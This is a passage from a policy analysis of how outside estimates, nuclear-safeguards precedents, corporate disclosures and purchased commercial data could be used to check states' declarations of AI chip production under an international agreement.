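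An analyst can also read the detection threshold from a published 90% interval. The threshold equals the interval's full width, because the interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the middle. Where errors grow in proportion to output, the threshold is instead the ratio of the upper end to the lower end. If the upper end is twice the lower end, as in most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, a state could declare just over half its true output without being reliably detected.

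### What combining sources gains

Averaging *n* equally good estimates with independent errors divides the standard error by √*n*. The average of three such estimates, each with a standard error of 10 per cent, has a standard error of 5.8 per cent. Reaching 3 per cent would take about 11 estimates, more than an analyst is likely to find.

Weaker sources are still worth adding. The best weight for each estimate is one divided by the square of its standard error. With standard errors of 10, 15 and 20 per cent, the weighted average has a standard error of 7.7 per cent, which reduces the threshold from 2.6 million chips to 2 million.

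Any error that the sources have in common survives the averaging. If *s* is the shared part of the error and *u* is the part specific to each source:

combined standard error = √(*s*² + *u*²/*n*)

Adding sources reduces only the second term. In the table, each estimate alone has a 10 per cent standard error, and in the middle column *s* and *u* are equal.

| Number of sources | Threshold if errors are independent | If *s* and *u* are equal | If all the error is shared |
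|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 2.1 million | 2.6 million |
| 10 | 0.8 million | 2.0 million | 2.6 million |
| No limit | 0 | 1.9 million | 2.6 million |

When half of the variance is shared, the second and third sources provide most of the possible gain, and the next seven add much less. An analyst should then look for a source with different weaknesses, such as importers' customs records, rather than another forecast of packaging capacity.

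A check on an estimate is weaker when both rely on the same assumptions, as one of Epoch AI's checks on its figure for CoreWeave shows. Epoch AI estimated, largely from power capacity, that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. For the check, it multiplied CoreWeave's power capacity by the computing power per megawatt it had estimated for a data centre in Abilene, Texas, and got 734,000. The two figures differ by only 6 per cent, but both rely on Epoch AI's assumptions about power use, so one mistake could have made both too high or too low.

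Its other check used revenue. At assumed rental prices and utilisation, the estimated chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. This is better evidence because customers' payments do not depend on how Epoch AI converts power into chips. It is still not very precise, because if rental prices were 10 per cent lower than assumed, CoreWeave would have needed 11 per cent more chips to earn the same revenue.

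Two independent estimates with 10 per cent standard errors should typically differ by about 14 per cent. If they stay within 2 or 3 per cent of each other year after year, either they are much more accurate than claimed or they share a source.

### What several years of data add

A state that hides the same number of chips every year becomes easier to catch over time if the estimating errors are independent from year to year. Over *T* years, the hidden total grows in proportion to *T*, while the standard error of the estimated total grows only in proportion to √*T*. With a 10 per cent standard error, the detection threshold falls from 2.6 million chips a year to 1.2 million after five years.

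The error from a constant bias, by contrast, accumulates as fast as the hidden total. If an analyst always assumes a chip price that is 5 per cent too high, the estimate will be roughly 400,000 chips too low every year. The state could then leave 400,000 chips a year out of its declaration, enough for four large clusters, and the average gap between estimate and declaration would stay at zero.

The table shows the yearly threshold when the total standard error is 10 per cent, including a constant bias of about 5 per cent whose direction the analyst does not know.

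| Years of data | Threshold per year, no constant bias | Threshold per year, with constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |
| 5 | 1.2 million | 1.7 million |
| 10 | 0.8 million | 1.5 million |
| No limit | 0 | 1.3 million |

The number of chips a state can accumulate keeps rising even where the yearly threshold falls. At the five-year thresholds, the state would have hidden 5.9 million chips without the bias or 8.3 million with it.

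Estimates that were consistently too high would make false alarms about honest states more likely. If they were always 5 per cent too high, and the yearly errors were otherwise independent with a standard error of 10 per cent, the chance of a false alarm after five years would be about 30 per cent instead of 5.

The parties could remove a constant bias from the analyst's estimates by comparing them with factory records from before the agreement, when states had less reason to hide output. With five years of data from before the agreement and five from after, the yearly threshold in the last column would fall from 1.7 million to 1.4 million. The gain is modest because the earlier estimates also contain random errors. It would disappear if the bias changed along with chip prices, or if the state had falsified the earlier records.

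### Chips with and without known owners

Another approach is to estimate how many existing chips have no known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this with Epoch AI's data. Of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide in its count, 15.7 million are traced to the company that owns them and 1.12 million are attributed to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

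Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The inference is too strong, first because the total of 20.2 million is an estimate of what known companies sold and may leave out some chips. An error of 5 per cent would be about a million chips, as many as the supposed remainder.

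The word "traced" is also too strong for the data. Epoch AI mostly divided its estimate of Nvidia's sales among the likely buyers, rather than following individual chips to their owners. It had even less evidence for AMD's chips, and put Meta's share in 2025 at 30 to 60 per cent. An error of one percentage point in one company's share of all 20.2 million chips would change that company's estimated total by 202,000 chips.

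Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are either. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that Epoch AI had identified facilities holding only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million. Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities, so a wider search should find more. Until then, a state that controlled or could pressure a known owner might use chips from the 15.7 million in a secret cluster. The 1.12 million attributed to China pose the same problem. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, which would not help an inspector checking China.

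The reduction from 4.5 million to one million is a judgement, and it holds only if investigators can trace nearly four-fifths of the chips that Epoch AI could not assign to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number with no known owner at "hundreds of thousands to millions". If the untraced share stayed at 22 per cent, every further 8 million chips would add about 1.8 million untraced chips.

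Koopmanschap and Barten count chips here but measure hidden facilities in H100-equivalents, and the conversion depends on the type of chip. A million chips that matched the average in CoreWeave's estimated fleet would equal almost 1.6 million H100-equivalents. A million older or export-restricted chips could equal far fewer.

Electricity probably limits the size of a single hidden cluster more tightly than the chip count does. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so a million would need about a gigawatt. They think satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts if nobody is concealing them, and that even a state would struggle to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place.

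A state could avoid that limit by spreading the chips out. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s split across 20 sites of 5,000, each site drawing about 6 megawatts, and judge that a state could probably hide all 20. They expect such a split to become practical with advances in distributed training, which trains one model across distant sites. If this cost 30 per cent more than training in one place, they think a determined state could easily afford it. The total number of untraced chips would then matter more than the largest number at any one site.

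### The comparison with nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have done the same arithmetic for decades. They compare the amount of material a plant should have, according to its records, with the amount they measure. The difference, called material unaccounted for, resembles the residual between chip parts and known chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

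*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes a calculation that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1990 for Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant designed to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Miller used the same multiplier of about 3.3, for the same 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and 95 per cent chance of detection. With a measurement error of 1 per cent and one full inventory a year, the smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect was 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

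The calculation implies that about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium would pass through the plant each year, so a 1 per cent error would be 75 kilograms, nine times the amount of concern.

| | Quantity of concern | Share of yearly output | Standard error | Detection threshold | Threshold ÷ quantity of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium at Rokkasho | 8 kg | 0.1% | 1% | 246 kg | 31 |
| AI chips, good estimate | 100,000 | 1.25% | 10% | 2.6 million | 26 |
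| AI chips, very good estimate | 100,000 | 1.25% | 3% | 0.8 million | 8 |

By this measure, outside estimates of chip output would do no worse than plutonium accounting despite their larger errors, because 100,000 chips are a bigger share of a year's chip production than 8 kilograms is of a year's plutonium production. This result depends entirely on the choice of 100,000, and no agreement has yet set a significant quantity for chips.

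The nuclear negotiators left that work to a technical advisory group. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group found four terms that needed numbers: significant quantity, timely detection, risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm. A chip agreement would need numbers for the same four terms. For a time the IAEA also used a looser goal based on what measurements could achieve. Lyman reports that the IAEA had dropped this goal by 1991, and suggests that one effect of dropping it was to hide how little the accounting could detect.

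Small, persistent errors can build up, as they did at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kilograms. Instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15 per cent, so inspectors could not rule out that 8 kilograms had gone elsewhere. The operator spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment before it could report, in late 1996, that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for.

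The other plant separated plutonium from used fuel. By 2003, it had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the estimated amount shipped to it since 1977, a shortfall of almost 3 per cent. Japan later attributed 147 kilograms of the shortfall to waste, leftover fuel casings and radioactive decay, but 59 kilograms remained unexplained.

More frequent inventories help in principle, because less material passes through the plant between them. Miller calculated that weekly inventories could detect the sudden loss of 8 kilograms. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate how much material is still in process. The operator of Thorp, a British plant, said it had a system for this fully working. In 2005 it discovered a leak of solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and the plant's accounting had shown nothing unusual for the first eight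 months after the leak began. Monthly chip estimates would face a similar difficulty, since uncertainty about when parts became finished chips would make up a larger share of each total.

Nuclear accounting still had this problem a decade later, when the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) concluded that the IAEA could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time.

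Inspectors inside a chip plant should have an easier job than inspectors at a plant that handles plutonium, because they can count finished chips one at a time. Plutonium moves through a plant as liquid or powder, so even an honest operator has to estimate some of it. Most of the uncertainty about chip output comes from watching the plant from outside.

### When the state can read the estimates

The threshold of 3.3 standard errors assumes that the state chooses its declaration without knowing the analyst's estimate, which does not hold when estimates are public. A state that has seen the estimate and knows the alarm level can declare just enough chips to avoid triggering the alarm. With a 10 per cent standard error, it could hide 1.3 million chips in an average year this way. If it had chosen to hide that many before the estimate appeared, it would have had a 50 per cent chance of being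 caught.

The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes a similar tactic called "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), in which the diverter takes an amount small enough to pass as measurement error.

Requiring states to submit declarations before analysts publish would help a little. But a state can make much the same estimate from the same company accounts, so the inspecting body would also need data that the state could not see. The inspecting body could also reopen old declarations when a company disclosed a sales total or a teardown corrected an assumption, because a state cannot fit its declaration to evidence that appears years later.

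A run of declarations can look suspicious even if each one passes. If the estimates are unbiased, an honest declaration should be above the estimate about as often as below it, so five in a row would all fall below it by chance only 1 time in 32. A constant bias in the estimates could produce the same pattern, so such a run would justify asking questions but not making an accusation.

Once declarations are public, analysts may also adjust their models to match them, as Epoch AI did with Nvidia's Hopper total.

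### A plant outside the estimates

The detection threshold does not apply to a plant missing from the estimates, because the standard error describes only mistakes about the producers the analyst has counted. Public data would reveal such a plant only indirectly, for example through its suppliers' sales.

The IAEA's early inspection system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. In response to these failures, the IAEA began developing new powers in 1993 to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. The stronger system has had no known major failure, but it also relies on tips from intelligence agencies and visits to suspect sites.

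The narrow supply chain should make a secret chip plant hard to build, as Scher and Thiergart argue. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert plants cannot make leading AI chips today because of the size and complexity required, and expect this to hold for some years. Few companies supply the memory, lithography machines and advanced packaging, so in the worst case the parties could halt production.

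This argument is persuasive for large quantities. At the prices and sales of late 2025, the memory for 2.6 million of Nvidia's B200 chips would be about a sixth of a year's world supply of HBM. Memory makers in other countries would have to leave that memory out of their records, or their customers would have to explain where it went.

Public data would be much less likely to reveal 100,000 undeclared chips made in a known plant. Their memory would be less than 1 per cent of the same supply, and the plant would already have the machines, suppliers and staff it needed. Inspectors know which plants to visit because the supply chain is concentrated, but that concentration does not make outside estimates of those plants' output more precise.

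China is the main exception because key components made domestically leave less evidence in customs data, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* points out. Koopmanschap and Barten also accept that covert plants will become more feasible if dangerous AI systems come to need fewer or simpler chips, but they argue that such a plant would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres using its chips. Scher and Thiergart raise the more speculative concern that highly capable AI systems could help develop new chipmaking methods that don't rely on the monitored suppliers.

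The number of undeclared chips that would cause concern may also shrink faster than the estimates improve. Scher and Thiergart cite research finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a task that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 11,000 in two years. To detect 11,000 missing chips in an output of 8 million, an analyst would need a standard error of about 0.04 per cent, or roughly 3,400 chips.

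## How secrecy laws and withdrawn disclosures reduce the data

Since 2011, companies have stopped publishing some figures that would help an analyst check a production declaration, and industry associations have abandoned others after members left. Secrecy laws also make it risky for people in the industry to supply the missing data.

Most of these losses have made it harder to foresee new capacity or identify buyers, but have had little effect on estimates of yearly output. Losing TSMC's revenue by node would be more serious, because within a quarter the estimated range for 5 nm wafers would be more than twice as wide.

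| Lost figure | When | Estimate it weakens | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide plant capacity | 2012 | Upper limit on wafers | Commercial databases of plants |
| Orders for North American chipmaking equipment | 2017 | Future capacity | Equipment sales and imports |
| SMIC's revenue by node | 2022 | China's advanced wafers | Equipment imports, teardowns |
| Nvidia's sales by billing address | November 2025 | Routes from seller to buyer | Subsidiaries' accounts, customs records |
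| ASML's new orders | 2026 | Future capacity | Chipmakers' spending plans |
| Nvidia's split between compute and networking | August 2026 | Chips sold | Earlier splits, statements on earnings calls |

### Figures that companies have dropped

ASML announced in January 2025 that it would stop publishing its quarterly orders because they fluctuated too much and moved its share price. Sterling (2025) reported for Reuters that orders had jumped from €2.6 billion to €7.1 billion in one quarter. ASML takes roughly 6 to 18 months to fill an order, so analysts lost an early sign of new capacity.

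The loss matters much less for checking a past year's output, because ASML still reports what it has sold. In the first quarter of 2026 it sold 67 new and 12 refurbished lithography systems, and South Korea accounted for 45 per cent of revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026).

In November 2025, Nvidia switched from breaking down its revenue by customers' billing addresses to using the location of their headquarters, according to News Made Clear's *Did Singapore disappear from Nvidia’s revenue table without explanation?* (2026). Singapore therefore no longer appears separately. Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, puts the Singapore business's external revenue at $104 billion in 2025.

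This makes it harder to spot unusual trading routes, but it hardly affects a production estimate, because few of the chips billed to Singapore were delivered there. If the $104 billion comes from accounts filed in Singapore, those accounts could partly replace the missing line.

Without Nvidia's split between compute and networking revenue, the range of the earlier estimate for the quarter to July 2026 widens from about 420,000 chips to about 530,000. Nvidia also merged its gaming, professional graphics and car businesses into one category, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports sales of graphics solutions as a separate segment*. Analysts can therefore no longer use gaming revenue to estimate how many of Nvidia's wafers became gaming chips.

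When a company changes its reporting categories, it can reduce the loss of data by publishing figures for the same period under both the old and new categories. Our World in Data (2026) compared eight quarters that Nvidia had reported both ways and confirmed that the new category was the sum of the old ones. It could therefore join the two series, but it could not recover the separate gaming figure for later quarters.

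SMIC's reporting change is more damaging because fewer other sources cover Chinese production. Since 2022 SMIC has reported its wafer revenue by wafer size instead of by node. Its 12-inch wafers include both advanced and much older chips, so an analyst cannot use 12-inch revenue to estimate how many 7 nm wafers SMIC made.

### Half-yearly reports in the United States

On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US-listed companies, proposed letting domestic companies file one half-yearly report instead of quarterly ones. The new form would require the same information but cover six months, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026).

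The semi-annual reporting proposal was not yet law in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harms. The SEC estimates that the change would save companies more than $200 million a year in total.

Half-yearly reporting would have little effect on yearly estimates of Nvidia's sales, but it would make estimates for shorter periods less accurate. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $75.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026 and $89.0 billion in the following quarter. If Nvidia had published only the total, an analyst who split it evenly would have put the first quarter 9 per cent too high and the second 8 per cent too low. Short-lived changes, such as the surge in memory purchases before the December 2024 export controls, would also be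 harder to detect.

The loss may be smaller in practice. Nasdaq, where Nvidia, AMD and Micron are listed, has its own rule requiring quarterly information, which would also have to change. Britain ended its requirement in 2014, yet many British companies still report quarterly because investors want the figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026). The proposal would not affect TSMC because it excludes foreign companies of that kind, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting* (2026).

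### Statistics that lost their members

Chipmakers once pooled their capacity figures in a quarterly report, Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), which published only totals. From the second quarter of 2011 onwards, those totals did not include TSMC, its smaller Taiwanese rival UMC or the memory maker Nanya.

TSMC left the fab capacity survey and said it considered detailed capacity information, including capacity by node, a trade secret, according to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012). UMC then left too, because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry remaining and the published result would have been "a data pool of one". Pooling data hides each company's figures only while enough similar companies take part, so one large member's departure can lead others to leave.

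The SICAS report covered 88 per cent of world capacity in the 1990s, 70 per cent just before the Taiwanese companies left, and 57 per cent afterwards. That last drop alone would make capacity appear to fall by 19 per cent even if no plant had closed. The American industry association that published the report announced the end of SICAS on 29 February 2012, with the report for the last quarter of 2011.

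While SICAS lasted, analysts could partly repair the totals by adding back the capacity that TSMC and UMC published in their own results, as Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) describes. That could not restore the breakdown by node, which an analyst would need to set an upper limit on AI chip production. Almost three years after SICAS closed, Jewell's *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (2014) reported that there was still no reliable global replacement.

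SEMI's *World Fab Forecast*, a commercial database, now gives capacity and node for individual plants. It may be the best substitute, but if TSMC still keeps its capacity by node secret, the database's TSMC entries must rest partly on estimates. The OECD has also published an analysis of capacity by node and company, but warns that node names below about 14 nm partly reflect marketing, so two companies' "5 nm" figures may not describe equivalent processes.

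Published equipment data has shrunk for similar reasons. SEMI ended its monthly comparison of orders and sales for North American equipment makers in January 2017, after some participants changed how they reported orders (SEMI, 2017). According to SEMI's *Billings Report*, the organization stopped issuing free monthly press releases on sales in February 2022 but continued the report. Sales figures can still help estimate existing capacity, though they come later than order figures.

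### If TSMC stopped reporting revenue by node

TSMC still publishes revenue by node, but if it stopped, estimates based on the last published share could soon be wrong. The share of wafer revenue from 5 nm chips fell from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 28 per cent in the third. Third-quarter wafer revenue was about $39.7 billion, on the earlier assumption that wafers bring in 85 per cent of total revenue. At $17,500 per wafer, the 28 per cent share gives 635,000 wafers. Using the second-quarter share would have given 749,000, which is 18 per cent too high.

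A careful analyst would allow for such changes. The table assumes that the price could be wrong by 9 per cent, and that the share could have moved by 5 percentage points after one quarter or 10 after a year. If the two errors are independent:

total error = √(price error² + share error²)

Here the share error is a percentage of the last known share, so a difference of 5 percentage points from a share of 33 per cent is an error of 15 per cent.

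| Latest node share available | 5 nm wafers in the quarter | Width of range |
|---|---|---|
| Same quarter | 585,000–695,000 | 110,000 |
| One quarter old | 617,000–880,000 | 263,000 |
| One year old | 512,000–985,000 | 473,000 |

With a year-old share, the range would be more than four times as wide. Its upper end would be 290,000 wafers higher, enough for about 12 million dies the size of an H100's. The analyst could narrow the range with plant databases or revenue from TSMC's customers, but that would require more assumptions about prices and products.

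Estimates of packaging and memory would not suffer directly, because they do not use TSMC's node shares. They would become more important.

### What the 2021 request obtained

Governments can ask companies for unpublished data. During the 2021 chip shortage, the US Commerce Department sent chipmakers and their customers around the world a voluntary questionnaire about inventories, backlogs, delivery times and purchasing, according to The Japan Times (2021). The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that the White House might use emergency powers if companies did not reply.

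South Korea's trade ministry objected that a U.S. request for chip supply chain information covered a vast amount of data, including operational secrets (Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. says firms may meet chip data request* (2021)). TSMC refused to hand over confidential information about its clients (Caixin Global's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021)). It responded by the November deadline but left out detailed customer data, and Samsung and SK Hynix planned to leave out details too (Reuters' *TSMC says it did not release any detailed customer data* (2021)).

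The department still received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker. Its published findings were mostly broad, such as a median rise of as much as 17 per cent in buyers' demand between 2019 and 2021 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2022).

The voluntary replies were useful for understanding a shortage, but they would not have revealed that dies ordered by Sophgo were going to Huawei. Inspectors would need customer records for that, and TSMC refused to provide them. An agreement would have to give inspectors a right to see those records rather than rely on companies to volunteer them.

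### Laws against disclosure

Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act can protect any information useful in production, sales or operations if the information is valuable, it is not generally known, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. TSMC's production capacity at each process node could qualify, in which case leaking it could be a crime.

A 2022 amendment to Taiwan's National Security Act added prison terms of up to 12 years for stealing trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for China or other hostile forces. The government's list of these technologies includes chip manufacturing at 14 nm and below. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people under the act over TSMC's 2 nm technology. The case concerned manufacturing methods rather than production volumes, but it could still discourage people in the supply chain from talking to analysts. This would most affect estimates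 of CoWoS capacity, which depend heavily on such people.

South Korea's industrial technology law also restricts what the government can release. Former workers at Samsung's chip plants and their families sought workplace safety reports as evidence of chemical exposure, but in 2018 the trade ministry found that the reports contained national core technology. Lawmakers then amended the law to bar public bodies from disclosing information about core technologies, with limited exceptions. Details of a plant's layout and chemical use could help an analyst estimate its output, so the restriction makes memory production harder to check. The best substitute is still the revenue that SK Hynix and Samsung publish.

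China's laws are broader and leave officials more discretion. Its revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" even if they are not state secrets. The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are not classified but could cause harm if released. An analyst in China who collected production figures from suppliers could not easily know in advance whether doing so was legal.

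China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without permission. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to an international inspectorate, so an agreement should settle the question explicitly.

Chinese company accounts may also become less informative. Rules in force since July 2025 let listed companies omit state secrets and, under certain conditions, delay or omit commercial secrets. Cambricon already leaves its largest customer unnamed. If it also withheld its unit counts, analysts would lose the best public check on their estimates of Chinese AI chip sales, and teardowns could not replace those counts.

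### How much secrecy is reasonable

Companies have good reasons to keep some production data private. A customer who knew that a TSMC node had spare capacity could demand a lower price. Competitors could use order data to learn when a new product was coming. During the 2021 dispute, people in China worried that the United States would use TSMC's data to sanction Chinese companies. A customer list compiled for arms control could be used the same way.

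The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for customer names and current orders than for last year's national totals. TSMC has published its revenue by node for years while dominating advanced chipmaking, so it would be hard to show that continuing to publish it would do serious harm. A reasonable minimum would be for each state to publish its yearly totals for advanced wafers, AI chip packages and HBM stacks, perhaps after a one-year delay.

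A national total would not hide a company's figures if that company dominates the country's production. Taiwan's total for advanced wafers would be almost entirely TSMC's, and UMC faced the same problem in SICAS. Publishing the total after a delay would reduce its commercial value, and companies could give inspectors more recent or detailed data in confidence. Outside analysts could still use the public total to test whether the inspectors' conclusions were plausible.

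### A duty to keep data public

Arms-control treaties offer a partial model. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's satellites and other technical means of verification. It also banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but it did not require either side to change its existing construction practices.

Missile telemetry is a closer parallel to company accounts. A missile on a test flight transmits measurements to its engineers, and the other side can intercept the signals to check the missile's characteristics. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, banned encrypting telemetry when this impeded verification. The two sides then disagreed about which measurements mattered for verification, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the rule. START I, signed in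 1991, had clearer rules that generally banned encryption and required the parties to exchange recordings.

A chip agreement should likewise list the figures it protects, rather than ban only withdrawals that "impede verification". States would promise not to forbid or discourage companies from publishing them. If a company stopped publishing a listed figure, its government would have to obtain the figure and give it to the inspectorate. A company could still change its reporting categories if it reported several quarters under both the old and new categories.

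The main difference from missile treaties is that companies, not governments, publish most chip data. But governments already set disclosure rules. Taiwan, for example, requires every listed company to report its sales monthly, and could also require yearly wafer totals. The United States would have to reconcile a similar requirement with the SEC's proposal, perhaps by requiring quarterly figures from large chip companies.

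Requiring states only to maintain their current disclosures would be unfair and not very effective. Taiwan and the United States would have to publish a lot, while China would have to publish little because Huawei is not listed and SMIC has stopped reporting revenue by node. A common minimum for every state would be better, even though China would have to begin publishing figures it now keeps private.

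Inspectors should not treat a withdrawn figure by itself as evidence of cheating. ASML had an ordinary commercial reason to stop publishing its order figures, but a state planning to hide chips could give the same reason. Requiring a replacement for any withdrawn figure would spare inspectors from judging the motive.

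## How an international body could buy and use commercial data

A body checking production declarations could probably buy most of the outside data it needs for a few million dollars a year. Keeping access would be harder, because governments can pressure the companies that sell the data. The body would also need a fair way to move from a commercial estimate to a finding against a state. The IAEA has used purchased data for over two decades, mainly to decide what to ask a state and where to send inspectors.

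### What the IAEA and the UN do

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information the IAEA uses about a state's nuclear programme: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, scientific papers, trade data and commercial satellite images. Analysts compare the three and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

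The IAEA collects public documents in a database it built, which searches the web for nuclear keywords and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item with a country, a facility and a stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and predicts how relevant it is. An analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards the item. This review takes an analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

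Krawec rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible because researchers could build it from public sources without any government's permission. It would work well for company accounts and announcements of new plants. It would also collect many copies of the same estimate, as happened with estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity, so each entry should record where its figure first appeared.

The IAEA can select satellite images directly from a provider's online catalogue, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). It also uses radar satellites and satellites that often pass over the same place.

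The IAEA's regular budget for verification has been around €150 million a year. This covers inspections, but new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). The 17 capabilities the IAEA most wants outside help with include processing new kinds of satellite data. A chip inspectorate should not depend on voluntary contributions for the data it buys. The United States, China, Japan and South Korea all run support programmes for the IAEA, and they would also be among the main states making chip declarations. If they funded the inspectorate's data voluntarily, any of them could stop paying for data that embarrassed it.

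UN sanctions panels have worked with far fewer people. The panel on North Korea had eight experts, who combined commercial ship-tracking data, satellite images and customs statistics with information from governments. North Korea publishes no trade statistics, so the panel checked other countries' records of trade with it and asked those countries about suspicious entries. Some replied that a customs official had confused the codes for North and South Korea.

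The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea could question governments but could not inspect anything inside the country. It closed in April 2024 after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. A chip inspectorate would need a permanent mandate, because a state under suspicion could wait for a temporary one to expire.

### A finding from satellite images

In February 2026, the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, Iran. Iran had stored uranium there enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Iran had not let inspectors into its enrichment sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. The IAEA called for inspections without further delay, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), which carries a Reuters story.

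The images were good evidence that someone was using the entrance, but they could not show what the vehicles carried. Nine more months of images did not make up for the lack of a visit. In November, the IAEA still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

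### What a chip inspectorate would buy

| Purchase | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market-research subscriptions | Packaging capacity and memory sales | Several may repeat one unnamed source |
| Plant databases | Capacity and node of each plant | Some entries are estimates |
| Shipment-level trade records | Buyers, routes and false descriptions | Many countries do not release them |
| Teardown reports | Foundry, die size and memory maker | Few samples, often late |
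| Satellite images | Construction and activity | No count of chips |

Sellers often quote prices only on request, and the price depends on how many people may use the data, so a rough budget has to rest on assumptions. If an existing image costs $25 per square kilometre and the minimum order is 25 square kilometres, one image costs $625. Weekly images of 20 plants, about the number that make cutting-edge AI chips, would cost $650,000 a year. Ten research subscriptions at $100,000 each would add $1 million. Buying the 59 chips needed to look for a supplier with a 5 per cent share would add $1.5 million, before laboratory fees.

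Even if actual prices were three times as high as these, the total would be under $10 million. Images taken to order would cost more than existing ones, but the inspectorate would need them only occasionally.

The IAEA is a better model for buying teardowns than for the other purchases. It sends samples to a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories, at the European Commission and in 13 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It regularly has laboratories analyse comparable samples to check the quality of their results. A chip inspectorate could likewise send dies from the same wafer to laboratories in several countries, along with some dies whose maker it already knew. A state would then find it harder to dismiss the result as one company's opinion.

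### What satellite images show of a chip plant

Satellite images with a resolution finer than half a metre let an analyst measure the height and volume of buildings and tell cars from containers, according to *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* (Lafitte, Johnson et al., 2021). At a nuclear site, IAEA analysts look for cooling systems, electrical switchyards, deliveries and building materials, all of which are also found at a chip plant. Radar images can show changes at night or through cloud, and one company, Planet Labs, could photograph a given place seven times a day on average.

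Dates are probably the most useful information an analyst could get from these images. Estimates of TSMC's packaging output in 2025 ranged from 548,000 to 743,000 wafers, depending on when the new machines started running. If an image from July showed a packaging plant without a roof, none of the machines meant for it could have been running in April. The analyst could then rule out the highest totals.

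Images could also reveal a plant missing from a state's declaration. A large fab needs a big power supply, water treatment and gas storage, which are hard to disguise during construction. A packaging plant would be harder to recognise, because from above it may look like any other factory.

None of this data shows how many chips a plant actually makes. An analyst can estimate a plant's maximum capacity from its floor area, as Commercial Times did for a TSMC site in Tainan, but cannot see how many machines are inside or which chips they are making. A switch from phone processors to AI chips would not be visible from outside.

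Heat is not much better. It is a poor measure of how many wafers a fab finishes, because the fab has to cool and filter the air in its cleanrooms even when some machines are idle. Lafitte and colleagues call heat the most relevant sign of industrial activity, although the thermal images on sale in 2021 were sharp enough only for large facilities, which include many fabs.

Counting trucks would not work either, because chips are so small. The 2,400 wafers needed for 100,000 H100s would fit in 96 carriers of 25 wafers each, and one truck could take them all.

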